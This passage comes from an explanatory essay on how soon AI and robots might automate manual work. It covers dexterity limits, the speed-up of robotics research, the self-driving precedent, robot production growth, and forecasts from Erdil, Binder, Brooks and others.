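Erdil distinguished working in person from working with one's hands. Teachers and pharmacists usually have to be present, but their jobs don't require much dexterity. If dexterity is the obstacle, machines could take over much of a teacher's or pharmacist's work before they can do a mechanic's.

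In the podcast, recorded around May 2025, Erdil applied the same argument to cognitive work. Nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan, notice that it isn't working and change it, so this ability may also be old, highly refined and hard to reproduce. Erdil therefore expected that AI would take about 30 years to be able to do every job a person could do remotely, despite its rapid progress in mathematics. Barnett's estimate for AI that could transform the economy was closer to 10 to 15 years.

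If Erdil is right about remote work, AI could finish automating it at about the same time as manual work, in the 2050s, even though machines would have been proving theorems for decades by then. But Erdil has tended to forecast slower progress than actually occurred, and said in the podcast that they had underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

### If AI does the robotics research

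Robotics researchers do much of their work on a computer, where AI can help. They write control code, build simulations, design experiments and analyze the results. In October 2026, Williams expected roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, and thought this might significantly speed up the field.

AI already does parts of this work. Astra's control program succeeded 60% of the time in Toropov's simpler test, RoboWorld's scores from generated video closely matched real results, and AutoEval ran about 500 real attempts a day with little human help. People still decided what to test.

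These results don't show how much faster a whole laboratory could work. That depends on how much of its time goes into physical work. If a fraction *f* of the research takes place on a computer, and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by

*S* = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*].

The shares in the table are invented, and AI is assumed to make the computer work ten times faster.

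| Share of research done on a computer | Overall speed-up | Time for ten years of research | Maximum speed-up, if computer work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5.5 years | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 2.8 years | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 1.5 years | 20 times |

A laboratory that spends half its time resetting objects and repairing grippers can therefore at most double its speed, however good the AI is. Simulators help more than the formula implies because they move experiments onto the computer, which increases *f*. A good researcher, human or AI, can also reduce the physical work by choosing experiments that each answer more questions.

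METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Nearly all experiments in that field run on computers, so robotics would probably speed up less at first. If robotics progress did double in speed, a ten-year lag would shrink to five years, assuming the date of cognitive automation stayed the same.

### AI directing human hands

AI could change physical work before robots can handle objects well, by telling people what to do. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organization Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill treat this as the first phase of an "industrial explosion", or very rapid growth in physical production. In their second phase, machines build more machines without human help, and in the third, factories make things with atomic precision.

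An AI that could see through a worker's headset might guide an inexperienced person through a boiler repair. Physical industries could then benefit from cognitive AI while still employing people. Binder thinks factories might even hire more people during the early years of a robot boom, because rising prices would make their output more valuable. Well-guided workers would reduce the need for robots, but their headsets would also record the varied data that robots lack, so this guidance could either slow or speed up physical automation.

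Instructions alone are not enough for some tasks. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has operated on the brains of hundreds of mice. She finds the surgery hard to teach because each skull is slightly different and she adjusts by sight and feel. A beginner can take 30 minutes just to position the anesthetized mouse. An AI could tell the beginner which brain region to aim for, but it would have the same trouble putting the technique into words.

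The lag in physical automation also limits AI-led science, because an AI can propose experiments far faster than people can carry them out. Laboratories automated routine work long ago. A machine introduced in 1957 ran 60 blood tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. But Nautilus reports that only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use have automated versions. An ordinary centrifuge costs $2,000, while an automated one costs $80,000.

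Medra AI, a start-up, wants general-purpose robots to use the cheap instruments. Its founder, Michelle Lee, said the company would switch to humanoids in three years, but when pressed she put full human dexterity five to ten years away. Goldberg called the plan "science fiction" and said of human dexterity, "We're not even close." Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks laboratories need dexterous hands rather than humanoids, since an arm could just as well hang from the ceiling. Mathematics doesn't require laboratory work, which may be one reason so many of AI's best-known results in 2026 were mathematical.

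### Installing, repairing and fencing in robots

A robot may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it to do so. In a 2024 passage quoted in Understanding AI, Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years.

A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. More general AI models should make robots cheaper to set up, but it can be hard to find out why a neural network failed.

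These costs may not be decisive. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If installation doubled the cost to $60,000 and the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it would pay for itself in 8,000 hours, or 13 months. Many employers would still accept that wait. The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the wages of someone to deal with the robot's mistakes, which could easily be the largest of the three.

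Some robots can't yet work for long without a break. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, used to be able to carry a light box for only about five minutes before it needed half an hour or more to cool down. An analyst told a podcast in July 2026 that it now works for 5 to 15 minutes at a time, with 10-minute rests. Agility Robotics had a different problem. Some of its robots began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. A short demonstration would not have revealed that fault, and better AI would not have prevented it.

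Falling robots are also dangerous. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size humanoid when it walks. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. Its center of mass has twice as far to fall, so it would hit the ground with about 16 times the energy. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers, but plans to let them work near people by having them slow down or stop when someone approaches. 1X has designed a light, yielding humanoid for homes, but still excludes families with young children from its trials. Robots on wheels avoid much of the problem but can't climb stairs.

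Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, point out that existing safety standards aim to prevent forceful collisions. Most jobs that involve contact therefore require a fence or similar equipment, which is tolerable in a factory but impossible when a robot is helping someone out of bed. The EU's AI Act treats most advanced robots as high-risk, and Alt and colleagues say there are no good technical ways yet to meet its monitoring and oversight requirements. They doubt that safety concerns will always delay deployment, though, since companies have introduced dangerous machines before and may do so again under competitive pressure.

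### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars show how long the step from demonstration to widespread use can take. Understanding AI lists several confident forecasts from 2015 and 2016.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015: Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, was committed to making sure that an 11-year-old son would not need a driving license in four and a half years | Teenagers still need one |
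| 2016: Ford would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021 | It did not |
| 2016: Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | They did not |
| 2016: Zimmer expected car ownership to "go the way of the DVD" by 2025 | Most American households still own cars |

Google's project became Waymo, which by early September 2026 offered driverless taxis in 11 cities. Nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. Waymo's cars also still need human help. Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and related posts that customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff tell the cars what to do in confusing situations, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

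Progress can still be fast once a service works. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and roughly doubled its coverage in a year. If it kept doubling, it would reach 50 cities in late 2028. Brooks predicted in 2018 that this would not happen before 2028.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that learning for robot manipulation feels the way self-driving did in 2015. If manipulation took as long to develop, robots would be doing varied manual work in a limited number of places by about 2037.

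Robots might progress faster than self-driving cars because some of their mistakes, such as dropping a towel, are harmless, and because it is easier to keep people out of a robot's way in a warehouse than to clear city streets. But they might also progress more slowly, because almost all manual work requires contact with objects, which a car mainly has to avoid, and because a household robot has to do many different jobs rather than just drive.

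### From one million robots to one billion

Even perfect robots would take years to manufacture. If the number of robots doubles every *d* years, the time it takes to grow from *A* to *B* is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*B*/*A*).

Growing from one million to one billion is a thousandfold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Years from one million to one billion |
|---|---|
| Six months | 5 |
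| One year | 10 |
| Two years | 20 |

With annual doubling, factories would have to build about 500 million robots in the tenth year, more than five times the world's annual car production. Replacing worn-out robots would add little during the boom, because most robots would be new.

Binder estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots staffed the factories and built more robots and factories, output could double roughly every year without new technology. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time to somewhat less than two years.

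Growth would be slower at first because few such robots and factories exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Annual robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If it reached 30 million and then doubled every year, the total number of robots built would pass a billion early in the sixth year.

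Brooks expects much slower change. He thinks a new idea typically needs 10 to 20 years of research before it works well in a laboratory. Software then often takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies such as home electricity and shipping containers needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy. Binder replies that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that adopting AI workers would be more like hiring skilled people than adopting trains. Binder's argument is more convincing for office work than for robots, because robots have to be built before employers can use them.

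### Forecasts from 2027 to beyond 2036

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects cognitive automation very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster's model had given this a chance of less than 4%. Because the forecast moved so far on one report, it could move back again.

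In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI could automate enough of the economy to survive without people as early as 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. That is only about three years after the scenario's takeoff in AI research.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI is already speeding up AI research |
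| *AI 2027*, 2025 | An economy that could run without people as early as 2030 | Very rapid progress once AI does AI research |
| Davidson and MacAskill | Three phases of industrial growth, with a case for output eventually doubling every week | Machines can build more machines |
| Binder, August 2026 | Annual doubling of output, after several years of construction; AI able to start this could come in 2030 or 2050 | Robots would end the shortage of workers |
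| Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years; trades safe "for a long time" | Shortage of data, and poor dexterity |
| Brooks, 2018 and 2025 | Dexterous hands generally available between 2030 and 2040; practical robots' dexterity still "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036 | Lack of touch, and slow deployment |
| Williams, early September 2026 | "Many years — maybe even decades" to overcome all the obstacles | Manipulation, unfamiliar settings, safety and maintenance |

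Williams and Newman both published sceptical assessments just before OpenAI released Astra on September 3. On October 1 Williams called the model "shockingly good at robotics" and said progress might be faster, but still considered the model far too slow for most robot tasks. Much of Williams's earlier argument still holds, because Astra does not solve the problems of overheating motors or broken cables.

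Newman's list, dated September 1, included planning, visual understanding and common sense as well as hands. Astra has weakened the case on planning, since it can work out on its own which object goes where. But it has not changed Newman's point that no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability of a human hand.

The forecasters disagree most about whether an AI that can do every remote job could also do manual work. Binder argues that it could, because engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave. Machines can also do skilled work when they are controlled well. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

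Operating a robot by remote control is a remote job, so an AI that could do all remote work would match a human operator using the same robot. Its physical abilities would then lag only on tasks that human operators can't do either, because the robot's hands are too clumsy or can't feel. But an AI that meets Lifland and colleagues' milestone of automating white-collar work could fall well short of this, because office workers don't control robot arms in real time.

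The best current evidence on this point is Arkhangelskiy's test, in which the best robot model took about seven times as long as a remote human operator. If general-purpose models close that gap soon after they master office work, forecasts of a short lag will look much more plausible, at least for jobs that today's robot hands can do.
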